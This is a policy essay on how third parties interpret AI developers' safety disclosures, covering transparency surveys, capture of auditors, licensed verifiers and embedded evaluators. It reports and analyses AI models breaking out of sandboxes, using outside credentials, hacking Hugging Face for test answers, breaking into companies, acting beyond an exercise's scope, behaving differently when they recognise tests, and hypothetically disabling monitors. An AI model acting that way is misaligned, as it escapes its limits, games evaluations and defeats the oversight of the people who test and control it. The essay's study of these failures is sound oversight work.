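# Who should interpret technical disclosures from AI developers, and how intermediaries get captured

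## What AI developers disclose and why readers need an interpreter

Companies that build large AI models publish technical documents describing what a model can do, how it behaved in tests, what safeguards are in place and what risks remain. A single document can run past a hundred pages. Hospitals choosing software, insurers writing policies and legislators drafting rules have reason to care about the contents, but few of them employ anyone who could tell a sound test from a poor one, so most need someone else to interpret the documents for them.

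Such a go-between, or intermediary, is a person or body that turns a developer's disclosures into judgments that decision-makers can use. Those who want the role or already play it include private firms with a government licence, non-profit evaluators, government testing institutes, and the insurers, large buyers and public critics who read disclosures for their own purposes. Finance has long relied on similar intermediaries, such as credit rating agencies, stock analysts and proxy advisers (firms that tell shareholders how to vote). All three have been accused of giving verdicts that served someone other than the people relying on them, which is a reason to ask who interprets AI disclosures as well as how good the disclosures are.

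### The documents and the laws behind them

The oldest of the documents is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short, structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and covers the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, that an outside tester had watched the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a model runs during tests, and read files outside it. Anthropic also reported there that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

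Earlier in the sequence, a developer publishes a safety framework that states which capabilities would count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The thresholds can be imprecise. In one biology exercise for the next version, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that this did not cross its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

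Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends more than sixty pages combining evidence into an argument about a single threat, misalignment in high-stakes settings (a misaligned model pursues ends its developer did not intend). The argument rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A third, that Anthropic has not missed severe and pervasive misalignment, depends on four further claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, the training Anthropic actually used, and the results of its alignment tests. The report acknowledges in its closing limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a reader doubts one of these claims, working out how much of the conclusion still holds takes someone who knows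 the field.

Developers began publishing most of this voluntarily, but laws now require some of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. It does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026.

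The European code and California's SB 53 both let developers withhold some information from the public. Signatories of the code send their full reports on the riskiest models to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where the risk calls for one. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore be fairly certain that a document exists, but much less certain that they can check it.

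### What the documents contain and what they leave out

Two large surveys have measured the contents. Both date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so practice may have moved since.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the lowest scores but gain little from reaching the highest.

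Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. For someone interpreting test results, the gaps in how companies report evaluations probably matter more. Most companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they often explained the methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects an ability to solve problems or prior exposure to the questions.

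The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in how the index was compiled. The team rewrote the indicators, added companies such as xAI, and had to find the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. But some of the drop reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. The index measures only openness, so a company could score well by fully documenting a dangerous model.

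The second survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model with 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. It scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result with little detail on method, and a 3 enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

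Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. The researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations on each topic, so an outside source nearly always had a result to show, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure detail rather than soundness. The survey left out joint testing with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because that testing covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. The survey therefore cannot show how well developers report on catastrophic risk.

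Many developers have stopped reporting information that they had shown they could report. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the sample, and reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the field after the third quarter of 2023. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, one employee of a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

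Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, for example by testing a model for bias if they have access to it. But an interpreter needs information from the developer to find out how much electricity a training run consumed or what the data labellers earned, and only about 8% of developers' reports touched on labelling and moderation work.

### Reading one figure: the sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

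Even a figure that a developer publishes can be hard to use. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that in Anthropic's tests the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

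On its face, this is a more than twelvefold improvement. Before readers can use it to make a decision, someone has to check the claim, judge the test, compare the result with those of other models, and explain what it means for that decision.

To check the claim, a reader needs to know who measured what, and in how many scenarios. Anthropic ran this test on its own model. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) also assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, but it studied the model's ability to do AI research, so its assessment in the system card doesn't support the sandbox figure. The number of scenarios matters because 3 cases in 97 and 31 in 1,000 both come to 3.1%, but the smaller sample leaves more uncertainty. Using standard confidence intervals, the first result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to almost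 9%, and the second with one between roughly 2% and 4%. In either case, the drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance.

The 3.1% is how often the model broke out of a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, not how often it breaks out in ordinary use. Multiplying it by a customer's daily number of tasks would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of daily breakouts.

The model's suspicion that it is being tested is a more serious difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In a LessWrong critique, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) pointed to a figure from another part of the system card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema,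 Anthropic gave little idea of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

The missing estimate matters because the overall rate of 3.1% could hide a much higher rate in scenarios the model didn't recognize as tests. Suppose it recognized the same share of sandbox scenarios, 43%, and always behaved well in those. All the violations would then come from the other 57%, where the rate would be about 5.4%. If it recognized 90% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be about 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5. The 3.1% could also overstate the rate in unrecognized scenarios, if the model uses files more freely when it believes they are fake. Readers can't tell which is the case from the 3.1% alone.

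Readers can also go wrong when they compare results. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by 0.2 percentage points. With independent samples, it would take about 60,000 scenarios per model to tell a gap that small from chance, so it is safest to treat the two as level. Results from different set-ups are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Readers should not average that 21% with the 39% from the sandbox, but it does give some idea of the harm a percentage like this can represent.

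The last step depends on who is asking. A hospital would probably not buy Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Pogorelec reported that when Fable blocks a biology request, the older Opus 5 answers instead, so the hospital would sometimes be relying on a model to which the 3.1% does not apply. The hospital's main questions are which patient records and passwords on its own network the model could reach, whether the barriers around them are stronger than the ones Anthropic weakened, and whether the logs would show a breach.

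To price the risk, an insurer needs to know the size of a typical loss as well as its frequency, and the sandbox figure doesn't measure size. It would also want to know whether all its customers could suffer the same failure in the same week, since many of them may run the same model. The pace of releases matters too, because a one-year policy based on the tests of Mythos 5 would have covered a model to which Anthropic has since released two successors that behave very differently.

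A legislator cares more about the next model and Anthropic's competitors than about this model. The legislator wants to know whether other developers ran a comparable test, whether a company that designs its own test would still publish a bad result, and what rate is too high. Engineers can inform the answer to the last question, but it is a political judgment about acceptable risk. An interpreter who builds an answer into a technical grade without saying so makes that judgment for the legislator.

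### Producing evidence and analysing it

These steps require different work, and one organisation need not do it all. In his notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, separates producing evidence from analysing it. Producing evidence means running new tests, such as trying to break into a company's systems. Analysing it means judging what the existing evidence shows, as METR did when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing combine the two, because the skills seem very different and it is not obvious that any organisation should do both. He also expects that when the risks are greatest, companies will report most of the relevant facts and outsiders will need to produce only a small part.

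If he is right, most of the outside work will consist of judging evidence the developer itself produced. An organisation could be excellent at running tests and still contribute little to that work. Translation into a decision fits neither category well because it requires knowledge of hospitals or insurance that a testing laboratory is unlikely to have.

Shlegeris also distinguishes conclusions that rest on public evidence from conclusions that depend on facts the published report leaves out. He calls the second kind evidence-laundering, though he does not mean it as an insult and would like a gentler word. The term covers a verdict of the form "based on private facts, things look ok", but not a plain measurement that readers must take on trust. Such verdicts are useful because a developer may show an assessor trade secrets or security details that it would never publish. But readers cannot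 follow the reasoning and object to it, as they could with a public analysis, so they have to trust the assessor.

Relying only on public evidence also has drawbacks. AI Lab Watch, a project that grades developers on what they publish, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. If the project had used its best guess instead, companies with unusually bad security would have benefited from disclosing nothing. Making companies easy to compare puts pressure on those that lag behind, but it also gives every developer a reason to share less with the assessor. No design seems to provide full access, full openness and comparable scores together, and the more an arrangement relies on private evidence, the more the assessor's independence matters.

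### How an interpreter gets captured

Capture is a lasting bias in an intermediary's judgment towards the party it assesses. Money, access, careers, social ties or a shared outlook can cause it. It does not require bribery or bad faith. A captured assessor may sincerely believe every verdict, which makes capture hard to spot in any single report. If it shows up at all, it does so as a pattern of errors that mostly favour the assessed party, whereas incompetence produces errors in both directions.

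Money is the most familiar means of capture. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting. It approved accounts that concealed the debts behind Enron's collapse in 2001.

An assessor can also depend on the assessed party for access. In November 2017 Disney barred the *Los Angeles Times* from advance film screenings because it disliked the paper's reporting on its business dealings in the city of Anaheim. Disney reversed the decision within days, after critics at other outlets protested, but a lone reviewer could not have counted on that support. Refusing payment does not remove this dependence. METR took no fee for its work on Mythos 5.2 but still needed Anthropic to give it access.

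The job an assessor hopes to have next can influence their judgment. Darleen Druyun, a senior procurement official in the US Air Force, negotiated a job at Boeing while she was handling the company's contracts, and later admitted favouring Boeing.

Social ties can lead to capture without any transaction. In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that some offshore drilling inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies. Their district manager said this was because inspectors and oil workers had grown up in the same towns and had hunted and fished together for years.

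Capture through a shared outlook is perhaps the hardest kind to prevent, because the people involved do not experience it as pressure. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulators and the company that ran the plant both assumed that a severe accident would not happen there, and neither prepared properly for one. A different source of funding, or a ban on moving between the regulator and the industry, would not have changed that belief.

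## The case for licensed private verifiers paid by the developer

American legislators have mostly looked to private firms to interpret AI developers' technical disclosures. Under the proposals they favour, the government approves a firm as an independent verification organisation (IVO), and a developer then hires and pays it, much as a listed company hires and pays its auditor.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and require developers to buy oversight from them. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", in which developers who submit to a private body gain protection from some lawsuits. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay published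 by AI Frontiers and the think tank LawAI, Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned his idea into model legislation.

### How the arrangement works

Both versions follow the same steps. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows what those steps could look like in law.

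The government first sets an outcome. The July bill requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. Because the bill doesn't specify a test or a pass mark, it leaves part of the political judgment about acceptable risk to verifiers.

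Next, the government would license verifiers. An applicant would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, the qualifications of its staff, and how it would keep up as models change. Before granting a licence, an under secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

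A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier only if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) put the frequency at two assessments a year in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, internal governance and safeguards were good enough, and report to the government.

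Finally, the assessment has a legal effect. It satisfies a duty under the FRONTIER Act, whereas in Ball's version it earns the developer protection in court. Developers will pay for that protection only if it is worth more than the cost of qualifying, so a voluntary scheme with strict verifiers and weak protection may attract none of them.

### What its defenders argue

Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, begin *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) with two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody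 had detected those break-ins at the time. The public learned of these incidents because the companies chose to report them, and Freedman and Hadfield argue that safety should not depend on that choice.

The FRONTIER Act contains a legal duty to report incidents, which would remove some of a company's discretion without any verifier. But a company cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. A verifier could look for unnoticed incidents, or at least judge whether the company's monitoring would catch them, though it might miss what the company's engineers missed.

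The argument from expertise is that legislators and agencies understand these models less well than the people building them, so the state should define the goal and leave the technical work to specialists. Freedman and Hadfield concede that most of these specialists now work for developers. They think a guaranteed market would draw engineers, security researchers and auditors into independent firms, and they say much of the skill already exists at the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the large accounting firms.

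Kalkar and colleagues are less confident about the supply of qualified evaluators. They describe the pool as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff and contractors, many of whom share friends and ideas about which risks matter. A licensing office can check whether a verifier owns shares in a developer much more easily than it can check whether the verifier's staff, having trained at the same few companies, overlook the same risks.

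A better argument is that verifiers can adapt faster than legislation. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. A statute that required a low rate of misbehaviour in a particular sandbox test would have become less useful once models like Mythos 5.2 began to recognise tests, and amending it could take years. A verifier can change its methods between assessments, and under the July bill it would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

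Competition should also keep verifiers efficient and push them to improve their tests. But competing firms improve what their customers reward, and here the customer is the developer being assessed. Developers want assessments to be quick and cheap. Whether they also want them to be accurate depends on what happens to them and their verifiers when an assessment is wrong.

The last usual argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to have it checked. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the economist Steven Shavell, who argued in 1983 that people who engage in risky activities know more about the dangers than outsiders do but may invest too little in understanding or reducing them. Charging the developer for verification means that the company that profits bears the cost, not the taxpayer. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

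The drug example supports making developers pay for verification, but not letting them choose the verifier. A drug company pays the Food and Drug Administration but cannot take its application to a more accommodating agency. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to pay into a common fund and have no say over who assesses them. Miles Brundage, who heads the auditing non-profit AVERI, has suggested a similar rule, that "auditees can pay but not select" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*). Even Anthropic, in a policy framework released in June 2026, suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. A reader can accept every argument for private verifiers and for charging developers, and still reject letting developers choose.

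Defenders of licensed verifiers could put more emphasis on access. A volunteer evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show, but a law can give a verifier the right to see more, as Illinois has done for its auditors. This advantage doesn't depend on who chooses the verifier.

### The laws and bills

State laws have put parts of the idea into force, but they differ on almost every point that matters for independence.

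| | Who must undergo an assessment | Who approves the verifier | Who chooses and pays | What the assessment earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No licensing body | The developer | Meets a legal duty |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Whoever commissions it; the assessed company may pay | Counts as evidence in court, but does not settle the case |
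| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted pilot) | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five verifiers | Typically the developer | Supports the company's case in civil suits |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | The very largest developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce | The developer | Meets a legal duty |

Of the enacted laws, only Illinois's SB 315 makes an audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the Californian bill, lists what an Illinois auditor's report must include: any material departures from the law's requirements, an assessment of the developer's internal controls, the methods and information behind the audit, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor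 signs the report. State officials can see the full version, and the developer gives the public a summary.

This audit mainly checks whether a developer did what the law and its own safety framework require, so a developer could pass while faithfully following a weak framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an auditor each year to check that they had followed their frameworks, and the very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the frameworks were adequate.

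Illinois also tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which barely exist for AI. Fathom, a non-profit, admits in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that AI assurance has no settled rules on independence and that its standards of practice differ from firm to firm. Business groups in California have cited the same gap to argue against compulsory audits. Lawmakers there removed an annual audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and by July 2026 the state had enacted no bill requiring an independent AI audit.

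SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, try to create the auditors first. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving verifiers. The working groups that help the agency must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly makes hiring a verifier voluntary and lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the verdict.

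Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the legislature gave its final approval on 30 August. Accounts of the bill conflict because it changed so much. Kalkar and colleagues correctly list it as enacted, while AI Frontiers reports that it failed. AI Frontiers describes an earlier version, whose main feature did fail.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the bill's successive drafts. At first, the attorney general would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year terms. In injury and property damage suits, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. Lawmakers then dropped the presumption and gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission, which was to write two tiers of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners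 could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has neither the presumption nor the commission. It keeps the licence, or something close to one, but drops most of the incentive for developers to seek it. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

AB 1405 requires AI auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029, and it bans anyone unregistered from selling such audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only forbids them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. That would cover a case like Darleen Druyun's talks with Boeing, but it would allow an auditor to seek and accept a job at the company the week after signing the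 report.

Connecticut's pilot comes closest to Ball's original bargain, since approval by a verifier helps a company in court without protecting it completely. Kalkar and colleagues classify the pilot's target as AI systems in use, whereas Illinois and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks. A hospital choosing software would probably learn more from a Connecticut assessment of that software than from a federal report on whether Anthropic's framework adequately limits the risk of a mass-casualty attack. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verifiers should serve such buyers from the start, and that a finding about one version of a system in one setting should not carry over to another. Their point holds even though one of them, Rumman Chowdhury, has a commercial interest in that wider market because she runs a company that helps organisations evaluate the AI they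 deploy.

The federal bill is still pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which received it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. If those proposals supply most of the standards, the choice of verifier matters more, because a developer that chooses its verifier also has some influence over the test it must pass.

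### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

Critics expect developers to look for the verifier most likely to approve them. AI Frontiers calls this a key design flaw and prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk. California's ban on fees that depend on the verdict does not remove the problem. A verifier that receives the same fee whether it approves or objects can still expect to lose next year's contract if it objects, even if the developer never says so.

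Fathom answers that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves unsound. The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides some support for this answer. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier had misled the government about its plan, departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or lost its independence from the industry. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the weakness in its report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act on the recommendation.

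That exception gives verifiers a reason to put bad news in writing, because a warning on file could save their business. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect them without helping readers tell which ones matter.

Whether the threat of losing its licence keeps a verifier strict depends on how often the government would carry it out and on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients who each pay the same amount. If it gives a strict verdict, it always loses one client. If it gives a lenient verdict, it loses its licence, and therefore all *n* clients, with probability *p*. Leniency then loses less money on average whenever *p* is below 1/*n*. To make strictness the better choice financially, the government would have to catch and punish more than one lenient verdict in five for a verifier with five clients, and more than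 one in two for a verifier with two.

Real verifiers also take pride in their work and want to win new clients, which encourages them to be strict, and they will not always lose a contract over a strict verdict. But few developers would meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so many verifiers would have only a handful of large clients, and the government would have to detect a lot of bad work to deter them. Catastrophes are too rare to expose much of it, so officials would need to find inadequate safeguards before they failed. That means checking the verifiers' work, which requires some of the expertise the government hoped to get by hiring them.

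The other part of the defence is reputation. Freedman and Hadfield hope that independent verification will become a trusted signal, like a clean financial audit, and a verifier known for approving anything could not provide that signal. This requires outsiders to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and Fathom's own interviews suggest that they can't yet. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, said that a pay-for-play business will always look less than impartial and needs an accreditor above it to enforce the rules.

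How much a verifier's reputation matters also depends on why the developer wants the verdict. If it needs to convince a sceptical insurer or a large customer, a respected verifier is more useful than a lenient one. But if it only needs to satisfy a legal duty, the obvious choice is the cheapest or most lenient licensed verifier. Compulsory schemes guarantee that developers will hire verifiers, but may weaken their incentive to choose good ones.

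Fear of lawsuits could fill part of the gap. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave verifiers immunity from suit except for wilful misconduct, so they would not have risked damages for careless approval. There is a case for some protection, because open-ended liability could scare competent firms out of a new market, but immunity that covers negligence leaves revocation and reputational damage as almost the only deterrents to carelessness.

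The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to have a second, randomly assigned verifier assess the same developer with the same access. If developer-chosen verifiers found serious problems about as often as the assigned ones, the objection would be much weaker. If they consistently found fewer, that would confirm the objection, provided the extra problems were real. Records of who hired whom would also help. If developers left verifiers soon after harsh reports, that would be evidence that they were shopping for lenient ones. If verifiers lost clients after missing a serious failure, that would be evidence that reputation gives them a reason to be careful.

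Without such paired assessments, evidence would accumulate slowly. If assigned verifiers found a serious deficiency in 50% of assessments and those chosen by the developer found one in 30%, a study comparing separate groups would need roughly 90 assessments of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference. With six developers each assessed twice a year, collecting all 180 would take about 15 years.

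Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and researchers outside government will see only the developers' summaries unless the state releases more. Meanwhile, developers are already choosing their own partners, as Anthropic did when it set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. The best available evidence on how such choices affect verdicts therefore comes from older markets in which the assessed party chose and paid its assessor, above all credit ratings before 2008.

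## The case for non-profit evaluators working inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that the team check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. This arrangement needs no licence and, depending on the evaluator, no fee. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals joined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

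### Why outside testing falls short

The first argument is that much of the decisive evidence is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) both argue that companies can't publish all of it and should show the rest to outside experts. Readers then have to take the experts' conclusions on trust, as in the evidence-laundering Shlegeris describes. That would matter less if the experts had settled methods, as accountants do when they inspect a company's private books. But according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra sees value in outside evaluators but thinks the science doesn't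 yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". If she is right, an embedded evaluator's measurements and reasoning are more useful to readers than its overall verdict, since another competent team might have read the same evidence differently.

The second argument is about timing. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging its successor's training. The danger also depends on facts that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere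 it runs. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which adds to the problem.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it practised on, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose an early version tried to switch off a monitor, and the developer penalised such attempts until they stopped. The finished model would pass a test for this behaviour whether it had learned to leave monitors alone always or only when someone was likely to notice. The training records might show whether the attempts stopped everywhere or only in the situations where the developer penalised them.

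These two arguments make a good case for deep access, but they don't establish who should have it, since a paid auditor or a government official could read the same training records. The case for non-profits in particular is that a licensed verifier may lose a client's fees by giving a strict verdict, and an evaluator that takes no fee doesn't face that risk.

Some of the evaluators are more financially independent of developers than others. METR has been a stand-alone non-profit since December 2023, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million over six months. Transluce, also a non-profit, is taking no payment for its work inside OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Brundage's AVERI relies on donations too, but it has mainly worked on standards and policy for audits. Apollo began in 2023 as a project under a non-profit sponsor and now also markets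 a monitoring product called Watcher, so a company it assesses could become a customer.

Two other organisations that developers have brought in are commercial. Goodfire sells tools for studying what happens inside a model, and Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Accenture is a listed company, and Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Brundage and colleagues want for-profit auditors to work alongside non-profit ones.

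The argument about fees therefore supports METR and Transluce more than it supports embedded evaluation in general. Even these two depend on developers for access, and working inside a company increases that dependence. An outside tester can keep studying released models after a dispute with the developer, but an embedded evaluator that loses access can no longer study any of what it was evaluating.

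### How much an assessor can conclude

What an assessor can conclude depends on how much they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, which the paper equates with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about one system. It might conclude that a certain version of a model refused dangerous requests under certain conditions, provided the company supplied the version it said it did. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as a whole, so it can also draw conclusions about how the company makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models internally. An AAL-3 auditor makes even fewer assumptions, so an honest mistake or an omission by the company is less likely to undermine the result.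 At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think anyone can yet audit at the top two levels. Suppose a developer showed an auditor the records of nine training runs but left out a tenth run. An AAL-2 auditor might hear about the missing run from an employee, or notice the electricity bill looked too high. At the top levels, the auditor would need to be sure no such run existed, which would require something like a complete account of what every chip in the company had been doing.

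A high level of assurance about one risk also gives readers no information about the others. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on unintended behaviour and the safeguards against it. An insurer worried about stolen customer data would learn little from these assessments, even if the assessors had deep access.

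### What the agreements allow

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues (2026) define an embedded assessment as one in which the evaluator has access to systems, people and confidential information comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The evaluator could work remotely or in the developer's offices, but working in the offices without that access doesn't make an evaluator embedded. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations so far have involved no access to developers' live internal systems.

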